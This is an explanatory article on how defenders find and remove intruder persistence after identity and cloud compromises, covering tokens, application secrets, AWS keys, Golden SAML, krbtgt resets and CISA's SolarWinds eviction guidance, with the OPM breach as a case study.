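# Eradicating attacker persistence after identity and cloud compromises

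## How access outlives a password reset

Persistence is any means by which an intruder keeps access after defenders have closed the original way in. It is worst when the intruder has controlled an organisation's identity systems, which decide who may sign in to everything else, because the intruder can then create new access in many places at once. Most defenders who learn that an intruder has someone's password start by changing it. This is reasonable, since roughly 97% of attacks on cloud identities still rely on password techniques such as guessing or trying stolen passwords, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a white paper from the German security firm ERNW. But an intruder who has had a working password for even an hour may have used it to get other credentials, and several of those can keep working after the password changes.

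Incident responders therefore separate containment from eradication. Containment stops an intruder's current activity, whether or not the defenders have found every way the intruder could return. Eradication, or eviction, removes every means of access the intruder holds or could use to return. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes much the same distinction in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), where containment keeps an incident from expanding and eradication may then have to eliminate "persistence mechanisms and entry points". NIST counts disabling a breached account as eradication. That may be right if the intruder only used the account to read mail. Disabling an administrator's account is closer to containment, because it stops whoever is using the account but leaves in place anything the intruder built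 with it, and the organisation will probably want to re-enable the account soon.

### Identity providers, federation and signing keys

An identity provider checks who someone is and issues tokens that other systems accept. Microsoft Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, is a widely used one. An employee signs in once, and the email, payroll and file storage services all rely on that sign-in. Many organisations share the same cloud service, but each has a tenant, a separate area with its own users, applications and rules.

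Federation lets a service accept sign-ins verified by another system, the identity provider. The identity provider sends the service, which NIST calls the relying party, a verifiable statement about the user called an assertion. The service verifies the assertion and opens a session without checking the user's password itself. A company can use federation to give its staff access to the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS) without separate AWS passwords.

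A signature is what stops outsiders from writing assertions of their own. The identity provider signs each assertion with a signing key, and the service checks the signature against a matching verification key. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require the signature to cover the entire assertion, including whom it describes and how long it is valid. Whoever holds the signing key can therefore produce a valid assertion for any user, and resetting passwords does nothing about it, since the forger never needs one. (With a stolen federation key, practitioners call this Golden SAML, after a common format for assertions.)

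In a federated system, the identity provider and the service each run their own session, and ending one does not end the other, according to NIST's *Session Management*. The service usually keeps its own account for the user as well. Under NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, that local account has a separate life cycle from the central one, and the service may let the user add a direct way of signing in to it. NIST warns that if the identity provider doesn't signal that it has closed an account, the service can be left with an account that an attacker could target. An intruder who came in through the central sign-in may therefore add a direct sign-in to the local account and use it to return.

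### Tokens, applications and cloud keys

After a user signs in, programs mostly use tokens instead of the password. An access token is a short-lived credential that a service accepts as proof of permission. According to Microsoft, access tokens from Entra ID last an hour by default. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. Microsoft gives refresh tokens a default lifetime of 90 days, or 24 hours for single-page web applications. Each use also yields a new refresh token, but Entra ID does not revoke the old one. ERNW found that programs that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as desktop and phone apps, can use the same refresh token any number of times, so a stolen copy can work alongside the owner's original.

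Programs can have permissions too. OAuth is a standard that lets a program access someone's data without handling that person's password. An OAuth application, such as a scheduling tool that reads staff calendars, is a program registered with an identity provider so that users or administrators can give it this access. The application is registered in its developer's tenant. In each tenant that uses it, the application acts under a local identity, which Microsoft calls a service principal.

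Microsoft illustrates this with a hypothetical personnel application that one company develops and two others use. When an administrator at each customer approves the application, Entra ID creates a service principal in that customer's tenant and assigns it the permissions the administrator granted. The recorded permission, called a consent grant, may let the application act for a single user or across the whole tenant. The developer can also add certificates or secrets, which work much like passwords for the program, to the application's registration. The application can use either one to prove its own identity when no person is signed in.

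Cloud access keys do a similar job on platforms such as AWS. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* explains that an access key consists of an identifier and a secret, which a program uses together to sign its requests. Each key belongs to an IAM (identity and access management) user, created inside the AWS account, who can have at most two keys. AWS distinguishes these users from federated users, who sign in through an outside identity provider and receive only temporary credentials that expire on their own. AWS notes that long-term access keys stay valid until someone revokes them manually.

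### Stolen credentials and created ones

Revocation means withdrawing a token, grant or right before it expires. Rotation means replacing a secret with a new one and disabling the old one. Which of them helps depends partly on whether the intruder stole or created the credential.

Defenders rotate a stolen credential because its rightful owner still needs a working one, and it should already appear in an inventory. When an intruder creates a new credential, it has no rightful owner who needs a replacement, so defenders delete it. They have to find it first, because a company could rotate every secret it knows about without affecting the intruder's credential.

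An intruder may copy a refresh token from an employee's laptop, or sign in with the employee's password and receive a new one. Revoking the employee's tokens deals with both. An intruder can also add a secret to a legitimate application that the business depends on, and this is harder to remove. Deleting the application would interrupt people's work, so the defenders have to identify which secret the intruder added.

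### An invented example

Suppose a company keeps its staff accounts in Entra ID and runs its servers on AWS. An intruder tricks an administrator into giving up a password and signs in with it. Entra ID issues a refresh token in the administrator's name. The intruder then registers a second sign-in device on the account, a phone that works without the password. Next the intruder adds a second secret to an existing application, a reporting tool that reads staff mailboxes every night. Finally the intruder uses the federation link to sign in to AWS and creates a second access key for an IAM user that a backup script runs under.

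The table gives the effect of three common responses, each taken alone. "The account" is the administrator's account in Entra ID.

| What the intruder holds | Reset the password | Disable the account | Revoke its sessions | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The administrator's password | Stops working | Useless until someone re-enables the account | Still works | Resetting the password |
| The refresh token | Stops working (at Entra ID) | Useless while the account is off | Stops working | Revoking the account's refresh tokens |
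| The second sign-in device | Still works | Useless until someone re-enables the account | Still works | Removing the phone from the account's sign-in methods |
| The secret on the reporting tool | Still works | Still works | Still works | Deleting that secret from the application |
| The AWS access key | Still works | Still works | Still works | Deactivating or deleting the key in AWS |

The entry for the refresh token under "Reset the password" is correct only because the intruder used a password to get the token. Microsoft revokes a token from a password sign-in when the user changes the password or an administrator resets it. A token from a sign-in without a password remains valid after the user changes the password or uses self-service reset to replace a forgotten one. An administrator's reset revokes that token if it is done from the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre, but not if it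 is done from the Azure portal. So if the intruder had also signed in once with the phone, they could still have a working refresh token after the real administrator chose a new password.

Rules differ between identity providers, so a defender cannot apply the table to another provider without checking. At Auth0, which supplies sign-in services to software developers, a password reset ends the user's sessions but leaves refresh tokens valid. Auth0's *Revoke Refresh Tokens When a User Successfully Resets Password* provides code that customers can use to revoke those tokens too.

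Revoking sessions is more dependable against tokens than resetting the password, because it works however the user signed in. The command in Microsoft's *Revoke-EntraUserAllRefreshToken* resets a date on the user's record to the current time, which invalidates refresh tokens issued before then and forces a new sign-in everywhere. Nobody can revoke a Microsoft 365 access token, so it works until it expires, according to *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In the example, the intruder can also sign in again because of the phone.

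Disabling the account blocks access through the phone and the password for as long as the account stays disabled. If the defenders re-enable it for the administrator without removing the phone, the intruder regains access too.

The usual emergency procedures combine several of these steps. Microsoft tells administrators to disable the user, revoke their refresh tokens and disable their registered devices. If the company also runs an older directory on its own premises, Microsoft adds two password resets in a row, to protect against an intruder who signs in with a stored, scrambled form of the password while the change is still spreading between servers. An IBM checklist also includes resetting the password and all of the user's extra sign-in methods, and resetting those methods is the step that would remove the phone.

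These measures all act on the administrator or the administrator's devices. The secret belongs to the reporting tool and the access key belongs to the backup user, so their rows in the table read "still works" in every column. AWS warns that even deleting a user's own password does not prevent access through its command line or programming interface, so cutting off all access also requires deactivating or deleting the user's keys. If the reporting tool had permission to manage users as well as read mail, the intruder could use its secret to create a new administrator and regain the access that these measures had removed.

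All of this access came from one password. A credential created by using another is a derived credential, and derivation can continue for several steps, since an access key with enough permissions can create more users with their own keys. The systems that hold these credentials seldom record which credential each one came from. Entra ID stores the new secret with the reporting tool, and AWS stores the new key with the backup user. Audit logs may show who created each one and when, if the company kept the logs, but they don't cause either system to revoke anything. The secret and the key therefore still work after the administrator's password is changed.

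Refresh tokens are a rare exception. Microsoft (2017) described how its identity provider ties a refresh token, and any refresh tokens derived from it, to the credential that the user originally supplied. That link allows a password reset to revoke them. If the phone, the secret and the access key had carried such a link, the company could have used cascading revocation, which withdraws a right along with every right derived from it. Without such links, the defenders have to work out what the intruder created and which access each item came from.

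## Working out how far the intruder got, and in what order to act

Incident responders use the term "scoping" for finding every system, account and credential that the intruder reached or could have reached. Scoping comes before eviction because defenders can only remove access they know about. One of the most detailed public procedures for both is CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021). CISA wrote it for US federal agencies after the SolarWinds campaign, in which Russia's foreign intelligence service put malicious code into Orion, a network monitoring product, and used that code to enter some customers' networks.

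### Trust boundaries

Scoping starts with the trust boundary, which encloses all the systems that rely on the same identities. Someone who controls those identities can potentially reach any of these systems. To map this boundary, CISA has agencies list their identity providers and then every system that accepts sign-ins from them. The list should include outside cloud companies whose staff or software can act inside the agency's tenant.

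The boundary of the affected network may not match the network diagram. For the SolarWinds response, CISA defined a network as any computers that shared a trust relationship or any account credentials with the affected Orion software. Under that definition, two offices with separate cabling and firewalls would count as one network if the same administrator password worked in both.

### Following credentials from system to system

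Within the boundary, defenders try to trace where the intruder could have gone. CISA tells agencies to list every credential stored or used on the Orion server, and suggests a "transitive mapping" of those credentials to the systems they accessed. The mapping is transitive because each system may hold more credentials, which may have opened more systems, so defenders repeat the exercise until a round adds nothing new. In each round, CISA's rule is to treat any credential seen on a compromised machine as at risk, and any system the matching account accessed afterwards as compromised.

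Suppose a company has 600 computers and network devices inside one trust boundary. On 1 September its staff find malware on a monitoring server and work out that the intruder arrived on 1 March. The server stores three credentials, for managing network switches, running backups and checking databases. Sign-in logs show that the switch account was used on 12 switches, the backup account on five servers and the database account on two servers, one of which the backup account had also used. That adds 12 + 5 + 2 − 1 = 18 systems.

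The investigators find four more credentials on those 18 systems, belonging to employees who had signed in there. The four accounts had also signed in to 11 systems not yet on the map. Those 11 systems hold no new credentials, so the mapping stops.

| Round | New credentials at risk | New systems | Systems on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 30 |
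| 3 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Malware on one server has put seven credentials and 30 systems (5% of the total) in doubt. Some of the 30 may be fine. The backup account signs in to its five servers every night, and an intruder's sign-in with it would look much the same in the log. CISA warns that when an intruder holds many credentials, their activity will often look like that of ordinary users. The investigators can take a server off the map if they can account for every sign-in to it, perhaps by comparing the log with the backup schedule.

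If an agency cannot confirm that all the activity was benign, CISA tells it to assume the intruder has the most powerful administrative credential on the affected server. In the example, this is the backup account, which has administrator rights on every server the company owns, including its domain controllers. These servers run Active Directory, Microsoft's on-premises directory, and each holds password data for every account in the directory. One unexplained sign-in by the backup account therefore raises the number of systems assumed compromised from 30 to all 600.

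This rule is pessimistic, and CISA applies it only to agencies that already have evidence that the intruder went beyond the initial infection. It seems right for them, because doing a lot of unnecessary work is better than risking leaving the intruder with an administrator's account. CISA adds that once an intruder has held administrator credentials, or an organisation has found forged sign-ins, fixing individual machines and accounts will probably not remove the intruder. The organisation should then treat everything inside the trust boundary as compromised.

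### What missing logs do to the map

Suppose the company in the example keeps its logs for 90 days. The logs begin on 3 June, so they miss the first 94 of the intruder's 184 days. If the intruder used the backup account to sign in to a domain controller in April, the investigators would still map 30 systems and see no sign of a mistake. The 30 is therefore better read as a minimum. CISA's pessimistic rule helps here, because nobody can confirm that unrecorded activity was benign.

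Investigators can realistically expect 90 days of audit history. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* (alert AA21-008A, 2021) reported that a standard Microsoft 365 licence included 90 days, while a more expensive licence included a year. Upgrading after an incident did not bring back older records. Some built-in tools could not retrieve records more than seven days old.

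*Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), CISA's joint advisory with government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, had already recommended keeping logs for at least a year. Many organisations did not manage this. SC Media reported that half of the 24 US agencies in a later Government Accountability Office review said gaps in their network and log coverage had slowed their response to SolarWinds and a second incident.

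Intruders also create gaps in the evidence. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory led by the US National Security Agency, describes intruders who cleared logs on network devices or turned logging off. According to AA21-008A, the SolarWinds intruder sometimes created a new application in Microsoft's cloud, used it to add permissions to an existing one, and then deleted the new one. A defender who later lists the tenant's applications will see the extra permissions on the existing application, but only the log can show where they came from.

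CISA released a free program called Sparrow in December 2020 to help with this part of the search. It looks for changes to federation settings, new credentials on applications and service principals, additions to powerful roles, consent grants, and sign-ins that may be forged. CISA said Sparrow is not comprehensive, because it focuses on techniques seen in recent attacks on identity systems. It also relies heavily on the audit log, so it cannot find a change whose record has expired.

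For that reason it makes sense to run a second kind of tool alongside it. CISA suggested one from the security company CrowdStrike, which examines the tenant's current permissions and settings instead of the audit log. A secret that an intruder added to an application a year ago may still be in the current settings after the record of its creation has gone. (CISA archived Sparrow on 27 December 2022 and no longer maintains it, according to the project page, CISA's *Sparrow* (2020).)

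### CISA's guidance before eviction

CISA's eviction guidance, AR21-134A, has three phases: pre-eviction, eviction and post-eviction. It applied to federal agencies that had run the affected Orion versions and had evidence of further activity by the intruder. These agencies had to finish the phases that applied to them by 16 July 2021, or within 90 days if they discovered the activity later. The guidance lists what to do and in what order, but leaves each agency to work out how.

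Scoping takes up most of the first phase. Besides mapping credentials, agencies look for forged sign-ins, search for traces of the intruder's known techniques, and check the configuration of every network device that the Orion server managed. They also collect more detailed records from their computers, starting with the most valuable machines and accounts.

Agencies spend the rest of the phase preparing the network. They remove firewall rules that nobody can justify, reduce the number of systems that can reach the internet directly, and make it harder for an intruder to move from one workstation to another. They record how the on-premises directory connects to the cloud, because they will have to cut that connection and may want to restore it. CISA also asks them to keep computers switched on as much as possible during the eviction, so that each one receives the changes. This is difficult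 with remote workers' laptops, and CISA suggests confining those laptops to a small separate network until someone has checked them.

Throughout, staff should discuss their plans only on systems the intruder cannot have reached. An intruder who can read the security team's email could learn the date of the eviction.

### The eviction itself

CISA tells agencies to complete eleven steps, fully and in this order:

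1. Disconnect the organisation's network from the internet.
2. Reset the key account that Active Directory uses to sign its sign-in tickets. Do this twice, because the directory remembers the previous password.
3. Remove the malware and backdoors found in the first phase.
4. Check the software on network devices against known good versions, and reinstall it if possible.
5. Remove any extra sign-in device that is suspicious or that nobody can account for.
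6. Rebuild or reimage affected computers. (Reimaging means wiping a machine and reinstalling it from a trusted copy.)
7. Take back control of the directory, with separate administrator accounts and dedicated workstations for using them.
8. Change all the secrets, including the password of every directory account and the keys that protect network devices.
9. Cut the cloud tenant off from the on-premises network and repair it.
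10. Clear stored internet address records, make computers change their own directory passwords sooner, and restart everything.
11. Verify that the earlier steps are complete.

The whole procedure requires three to five days without an internet connection. CISA's one exception is for an agency that can identify every compromised account and internet-connected machine and take them offline separately, which may leave the rest connected. Few agencies with a serious identity compromise could be confident of meeting this condition, for the same reasons that make the mapping uncertain.

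CISA doesn't explain why every step comes where it does, but most of the reasons are easy to work out. Disconnecting first prevents the intruder from operating malware on the network and reacting to the later steps. Restarting network devices in step 4 has to wait until both resets in step 2 have finished, because a restart could interrupt them. Rebuilding comes before the password changes because malware on an employee's laptop could capture the new password as the employee types it. The dedicated workstations in step 7 similarly give administrators a clean place to use their new credentials.

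After an agency disconnects its office network, an intruder with a working credential can still reach its Microsoft 365 tenant from anywhere, so the order within step 9 also matters. Agencies first review the federation links and remove unauthorised or unnecessary ones. They then set up cloud-only administrator accounts, protect them with a second sign-in factor, and monitor them for changes. They revoke all existing Microsoft 365 tokens only after repairing these privileged identities.

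If an agency revoked tokens first, an intruder who still controlled an administrator's account could sign in again and get new ones, so the agency would have to revoke tokens again.

CISA puts the repair of compromised applications after the revocation, which is open to question. Between the two steps, an intruder who held the secret of an application that can manage users could still create a new administrator, as with the reporting tool in the earlier example. An agency that has already found such an application would do better to treat it as a privileged identity and repair it before revoking anything.

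In step 11, the agency checks whether it has completed every task on every applicable system and account, and whether it has taken any machines where the work is unfinished off the network. It also checks for missing patches and for proper monitoring of the cloud environment, its privileged accounts and its service principals. These checks cover only the defenders' work, so a network could pass all of them and still contain a foothold that nobody had found. Evidence that the intruder has gone takes longer to collect.

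### After eviction

Before reconnecting, the security staff report to senior leaders on what they have done, what they have left undone and how much risk remains. CISA asks them to include "assumed residual risk", which can cover questions the investigation could not settle, such as what happened during the 94 unrecorded days in the example. The leaders decide when to reconnect based on their confidence in the work. CISA notes that discoveries during the work may add tasks.

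The agency then follows a 60-day plan for controlling administrators' access. Every remaining administrator gets a dedicated workstation. Powerful rights expire after a set time, and administrators must pass a second check to get them. The agency also strips its domain controllers of unnecessary software, accounts and, where possible, internet access. CISA expects this work to disrupt normal business, so the plan must include testing for whatever breaks.

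Agencies then report to CISA, again listing unfinished actions and remaining risk. They keep watching closely in the weeks after reconnection because this intruder had shown "extreme patience" after first getting into a network.

CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) presents leaders with a choice between the cost and difficulty of a full eviction and the risk of long-term, undetected spying. In *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats* (2021), Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, acknowledged that some organisations would need outside help. He said the aim was to reduce the likelihood of the intruder keeping a foothold, which falls short of guaranteeing removal.

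### Acting at once or waiting

A coordinated eviction takes preparation, and the intruder may keep stealing data while responders prepare. Responders have long disagreed about how much theft to tolerate during that time.

The five-nation advisory of 2020 gives many of the reasons for waiting. It lists early password resets among the common mistakes in incident handling, because the intruder probably has several credentials and will switch to another, create new ones or forge tickets. It also lists blocking the intruder's servers, because the intruder can replace them cheaply and the defenders lose sight of what the intruder is doing. An intruder who notices the response may also hide or do more damage, for example by setting off ransomware.

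The 2025 advisory from NSA and its partners recommends that, where possible, defenders determine the full extent of the intruder's access and then remove all of it at once. It warns that these intruders often break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to watch for signs of detection. A response on one network may also lead them to hide their access on others.

Responders may never learn the full extent of an intrusion. In December 2024, during the response to the Chinese group Salt Typhoon's intrusions into US telecommunications companies, CISA's Jeff Greene said the agency could not be certain it had evicted the group because "we still don't know the scope of what they're doing". He also said it was impossible to predict when the companies would finish, according to Dark Reading's *CISA Issues Guidance to Telecom Sector on Salt Typhoon Threat*. A company that waits to learn the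 full scope before acting could wait for a very long time.

In 2014, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held background investigations on millions of people, waited before evicting an intruder from its network. The Department of Homeland Security noticed data leaving the network in March. OPM then watched the intruder for two months with help from the FBI and NSA, according to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*. When the intruder got too close to the background investigations, officials evicted them at the end of May in a coordinated operation called the "Big Bang". They reset administrators' accounts, gave affected users new ones and took compromised systems offline.

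A second intruder had already signed in on 7 May with a contractor's credentials and installed a backdoor, according to a congressional report described by Krebs on Security (2016). OPM did not discover this intruder until April 2015. By then, attackers had stolen background files, personnel records and fingerprints in a breach that affected more than 21 million people.

Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the committee behind the report, argued that OPM should have secured its data and "pulled the plug" in March 2014, Dark Reading reported. OPM disputed much of the report, and the committee's senior Democrat did not support it. Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of information security operations, had described the decision in May as a balance between the risk of evicting the intruder too early, which had passed, and the risk of evicting it too late, which was growing.

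The case doesn't settle the dispute. Cutting off the first intruder in March would have ended that theft sooner, but the second intruder used separate credentials and might have got in anyway. The case does show that watching one intruder doesn't establish the full scope of a compromise, since OPM missed the second intruder while learning a great deal about the first. A review of all remote sign-ins before the Big Bang, including contractors', would have had a better chance of finding the second intruder, though a sign-in with valid credentials can be hard to recognise as hostile.

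Immediate action makes most sense when the intruder is destroying data, seems about to deploy ransomware, or is close to reaching something whose loss would seriously harm the organisation. It also makes sense when the intruder has only a single ordinary account and good logs show no sign of anything more. There is little reason to wait if the intruder already knows about the investigation. CISA's emergency directive *ED 21-01*, issued on 13 December 2020, gave agencies until noon the next day to report that they had disconnected or powered down the affected Orion products. The directive was public, so the intruders could read it too, and secrecy had little value by then.

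Delaying eviction is easier to justify against a patient spy who probably has administrator rights and several ways back in. The defenders need enough monitoring to learn something from each extra day, and a plan they can carry out at short notice if the intruder moves towards valuable data. A deadline also helps. If the logs are so poor that another month of watching would reveal little more about the intruder's access, the organisation may as well assume the worst and start the eviction.

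As a middle course, defenders can copy memory and logs before they touch anything, which protects evidence and delays action by hours instead of months. The 2020 advisory also suggests quietly reducing the privileges of affected accounts when it is important not to alert the intruder. This limits the theft, although an attentive intruder may notice. In the SolarWinds response, agencies disconnected Orion within a day or so, and CISA published the full eviction plan five months later. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, the joint 2025 advisory also asks defenders to balance complete eviction against minimising damage.

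All of this advice seems to come from responders' experience. A quantitative comparison would be hard because organisations that wait tend to face more capable intruders in the first place.

### Cleaning systems or rebuilding them

Once the eviction begins, defenders have to decide whether to clean each machine on the map in place, by deleting the malware and accounts they have found, or to wipe and rebuild it. Cleaning is quicker and leaves the machine's data and settings alone, but it only removes what the defenders know about. Rebuilding also removes hidden changes to the installed system.

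CISA advises reimaging a machine if a known malicious action altered it. If the intruder accessed data on the machine but there is no sign of alteration, the organisation may not need to reimage it. Suppose the company in the example finds alterations on six of its 30 systems and only signs of access on the other 24. It would reimage the six and could keep the 24 as they are, apart from changing every credential found on them.

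A compromised machine may show no sign of tampering because three months of its logs are missing, or because a skilled intruder tried to leave few traces. For a server that controls other systems, it is probably wiser to rebuild unless there is positive evidence that the machine is sound.

If the intruder has taken control of the identity system itself, CISA says the organisation must completely re-establish its identity and trust services. Against an intruder this capable, CISA considers a full rebuild of the environment the safest action in many cases. The 24 apparently unaltered machines matter less in this case, because the directory that controls them can no longer be trusted. Some companies rebuild even without evidence of such control, as Cloudflare did after a breach in 2023.

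During the SolarWinds response, CISA's directive of December 2020 told agencies to treat every host that Orion monitored as compromised and to rebuild it. Orion monitors large parts of a network, so this came close to an order to rebuild everything. On 6 January 2021, CISA replaced that part of the directive with more selective requirements. Agencies whose forensic analysis showed that the intruder had gone no further than initial contact could rebuild their Orion systems, reset the accounts those systems used, and return the systems to service. Agencies with signs of further activity had to keep the affected hosts disconnected and consult CISA before rebuilding them. Wiping a machine too early would have destroyed evidence of how far the intruder got.

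Rebuilding has limits. Reinstalling a laptop does not invalidate a refresh token that an intruder has already copied from it. Restoring a backup can bring the malware back, which is why CISA told agencies to label and isolate backups of the affected Orion versions. CISA also warned that the intruder had probably learned enough about Orion's code to find other weaknesses, which could remain after the malicious code was removed.

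A customer cannot reimage a cloud tenant the way it reimages a laptop. It could move to a new tenant, but it would have to move every user, mailbox and application. Under the 2021 guidance, agencies rebuild many of their computers but clean the tenant in place, reviewing its applications, mailboxes, settings and administrators one by one. Evicting an intruder from the cloud therefore depends more on good scoping than evicting one from on-premises systems does.

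### The Eviction Strategies Tool

The 2021 guidance gave one sequence of steps for one intruder in networks built mainly on Microsoft products. In July 2025, CISA released a free planning tool for more general use, which it announced in *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025). The tool combines COUN7ER, a database of individual countermeasures, with Playbook-NG, a web application that selects from them to build a plan.

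CISA contracted with MITRE, a US research organisation, to develop it. An investigator enters the techniques seen in an intrusion, either by selecting them from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, or by describing them in ordinary words. The application matches them with countermeasures from a collection of more than 100 and exports the resulting plan as a document or spreadsheet. According to CISA's *Rapid Remediation Playbooks at Your Fingertips*, users can also start from a template for a common attack, such as ransomware, or continue an earlier plan.

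When CISA released the tool, Jermaine Roebuck, its associate director for threat hunting, said that organisations had struggled for years to identify the right steps and put them in the correct order. The tool lets a security team produce a first plan for its own intrusion in minutes, without adapting instructions written for SolarWinds victims. The team still has to work out how far the intruder got. If the company in the example entered only what it had seen on its 30 systems, the plan would not account for the intruder's sign-in to a domain controller in April.

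## Replacing stolen signing keys: SolarWinds and forged tokens

By September 2019, intruders working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had entered the network of SolarWinds, a software company in Texas. They added a backdoor to the company's Orion software, and SolarWinds unknowingly sent it to customers in updates released between March and June 2020. The updates carried SolarWinds' valid signature, so customers had no obvious reason to distrust them. The security company FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a breach of its network, and announced it on 13 December 2020. The US government formally attributed the campaign to the SVR in April 2021.

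SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had probably installed an affected version. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies whose networks the intruders had gone on to enter, about 0.6% of the number exposed. People still confuse the two figures. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, wrote that the attackers forged sign-ins at "thousands of organizations", far more than the White House counted as entered by any method.

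### Why the intruders moved to federated identity

The Orion backdoor had limits as a long-term means of access. It ran on a server inside the victim's network, and defenders could cut it off by disconnecting Orion or blocking the internet machines it had to contact. The intruders also wanted email, which many victims kept in Microsoft 365 instead of on their own servers.

Some victims had linked their own directory to Microsoft 365 through Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), Microsoft's software for running an identity provider on a company's own servers. The security firm Mandiant, which tracked the intruders as UNC2452, found that they stole the signing certificate from AD FS servers. As Bienstock (2021), in *Abusing AD FS Replication*, explained, this let them enter a victim's cloud services as any user without passing multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof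 of identity such as a code from a phone. (Strictly, the thief needs the signing key that goes with the certificate, but administrators usually call the pair "the certificate".)

An intruder needs a lot of control over a network to steal this key, so the theft tends to come late in an intrusion. Once an intruder had copied an agency's signing key, disconnecting Orion as CISA had ordered was no longer enough, because the intruder could keep reading the agency's mail from anywhere.

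### Golden SAML and the two logs

In 2017, three years before FireEye's discovery, researchers at the security company CyberArk first described Golden SAML, the forging of assertions with a stolen federation key, according to the Mandiant post *The ‘Ghost’ in the Database* (Mathew, 2026).

A normal federated sign-in leaves records in both AD FS and Entra ID. Suppose an accountant opens their work email in a browser. Because the company uses federation, Entra ID sends the browser to AD FS. AD FS checks the accountant's password and second factor, and logs the check. It then writes and signs an assertion, and logs that it has issued a token. The browser carries the assertion back to Entra ID, which verifies the signature, lets the accountant in, and records a federated sign-in.

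A forger writes the assertion on their own computer, signs it with the stolen key, and presents it to Entra ID, skipping all the earlier sign-in steps. Because the signature is valid, Entra ID records an ordinary federated sign-in, but AD FS has no record of it because it wasn't involved.

Like a password change, multi-factor authentication does not stop the forger. AD FS carries out the second check and records in the assertion that the user passed, and the forger can write the same record. Mathew adds that the forger also bypasses conditional access, the rules that limit where and how people may sign in, though this is probably not true of every tenant. An administrator can set Entra ID to ignore the AD FS record of the second factor and run its own check, in which case the forger also needs the victim's phone. Other services that trust the same AD FS server may have no such setting.

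Defenders can look for forgeries by matching the Entra ID and AD FS logs. Mathew warns that neither is sufficient alone. For example, Entra ID might record 1,200 federated sign-ins in one day, of which 1,188 match a token that AD FS issued to the same user within the previous minute. Of the other 12, nine happened while one of the AD FS servers was failing to send its logs to the central store, and two came from a server whose clock was slow. The last is an administrator's sign-in at 02:41 from a network address the company has never seen. The investigators should treat it as a forgery until they can explain it.

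The comparison only works if the company was already recording the right AD FS events and has kept both logs for the period in question. It should exclude the many token renewals that programs make directly with Entra ID, since AD FS isn't involved in those either. The company also needs to repeat the comparison for every other service that trusts AD FS, using that service's own log. For powerful accounts, Mathew suggests looking for unfamiliar addresses, a change of browser, and assertions with unusual contents.

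An intruder who still controls the AD FS server can get around all of this by making it issue real tokens or by deleting its records, so a clean comparison doesn't show that the key is safe. Mathew's rule is to treat the signing key as compromised whenever an intruder has had the highest level of privilege on an AD FS server. This seems right, since copying a key may leave very little trace.

### Why one new certificate is not enough

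Microsoft's *Emergency rotation of the AD FS certificates* instructs administrators to create two new certificates after a signing key is stolen. Entra ID keeps information about both the current certificate and the previous one, which lets people keep signing in during a routine renewal. The stolen key might therefore still work after a single replacement. The second new certificate removes the stolen one from Entra ID's record.

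The table follows Microsoft's steps for a company whose AD FS servers generate their own certificates. A is the stolen certificate, and B and C are the new ones. The table covers the case where Entra ID trusts only A at the start and receives the new certificates at step 3.

| Step | AD FS signs with | Entra ID trusts | Does a forgery signed with A work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the replacement | A | A | Yes |
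| 1. Create B and make it the primary certificate at once | B | A | Yes |
| 2. Create C as the secondary certificate | B | A | Yes |
| 3. Update Entra ID | B | B and C | No |
| 4. Remove A from AD FS | B | B and C | No |

If the administrators skipped step 2, Entra ID would finish with B as its current certificate and A as its previous one.

The table also shows why Microsoft warns of an outage. In a planned renewal, other systems have time to load the new certificate before AD FS starts using it. In an emergency, AD FS switches to B immediately, and Entra ID rejects its assertions until someone updates Entra ID with the new certificate. Between steps 1 and 3, employees can't start a new session but the forger can. Administrators should prepare everything beforehand and run the steps close together.

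Companies that get their certificates from an outside certificate authority follow a slightly different order. They obtain B and C first and install both on every AD FS server. They then promote B, remove A, and add C as the secondary certificate before updating Entra ID.

Before any of this, Microsoft tells administrators to record the old certificate's thumbprint, a short code that identifies it, as it appears in both AD FS and Entra ID. CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* tells them to confirm afterwards that the thumbprints of compromised certificates no longer appear in the cloud tenant's federation settings, and they can use the recorded thumbprint for this check.

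Entra ID is usually one of several services that trust AD FS, and each has its own record of which certificates to accept. Suppose a company has 40 others. Of these, 28 collect new certificates automatically from a file that AD FS publishes, and 12 need someone to install the certificate by hand. Nine of the 12 do so on the first day. The other three now reject the company's staff, who will complain, but still accept tokens forged with the old certificate. One of the nine may have added the new certificate without deleting the old one, and nobody will complain because the service appears to work. The company therefore needs to confirm that every service has removed the old certificate as well as installed the new one.

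### The krbtgt account

Active Directory has a similar weakness. When an employee signs in to a Windows domain, a domain controller issues a ticket, which the employee's computer later presents to get access to file servers and other services. Domain controllers protect these tickets with a key derived from the password of krbtgt, a built-in account that no one uses to sign in. An intruder who copies this key can forge a ticket for any user in the domain. Practitioners call the forged ticket a golden ticket, and the name Golden SAML alludes to it.

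CISA's eviction plan includes resetting the krbtgt account's password twice because Active Directory stores the previous password as well as the current one. After a single reset, the stored password keeps tickets that a domain controller issued shortly before the change valid, but it also keeps an attacker's forged tickets valid.

| | Current key | Previous key | Does the stolen key work? |
|---|---|---|---|
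| Before the resets | Stolen key | An older key | Yes |
| After the first reset | New key 1 | Stolen key | Yes |
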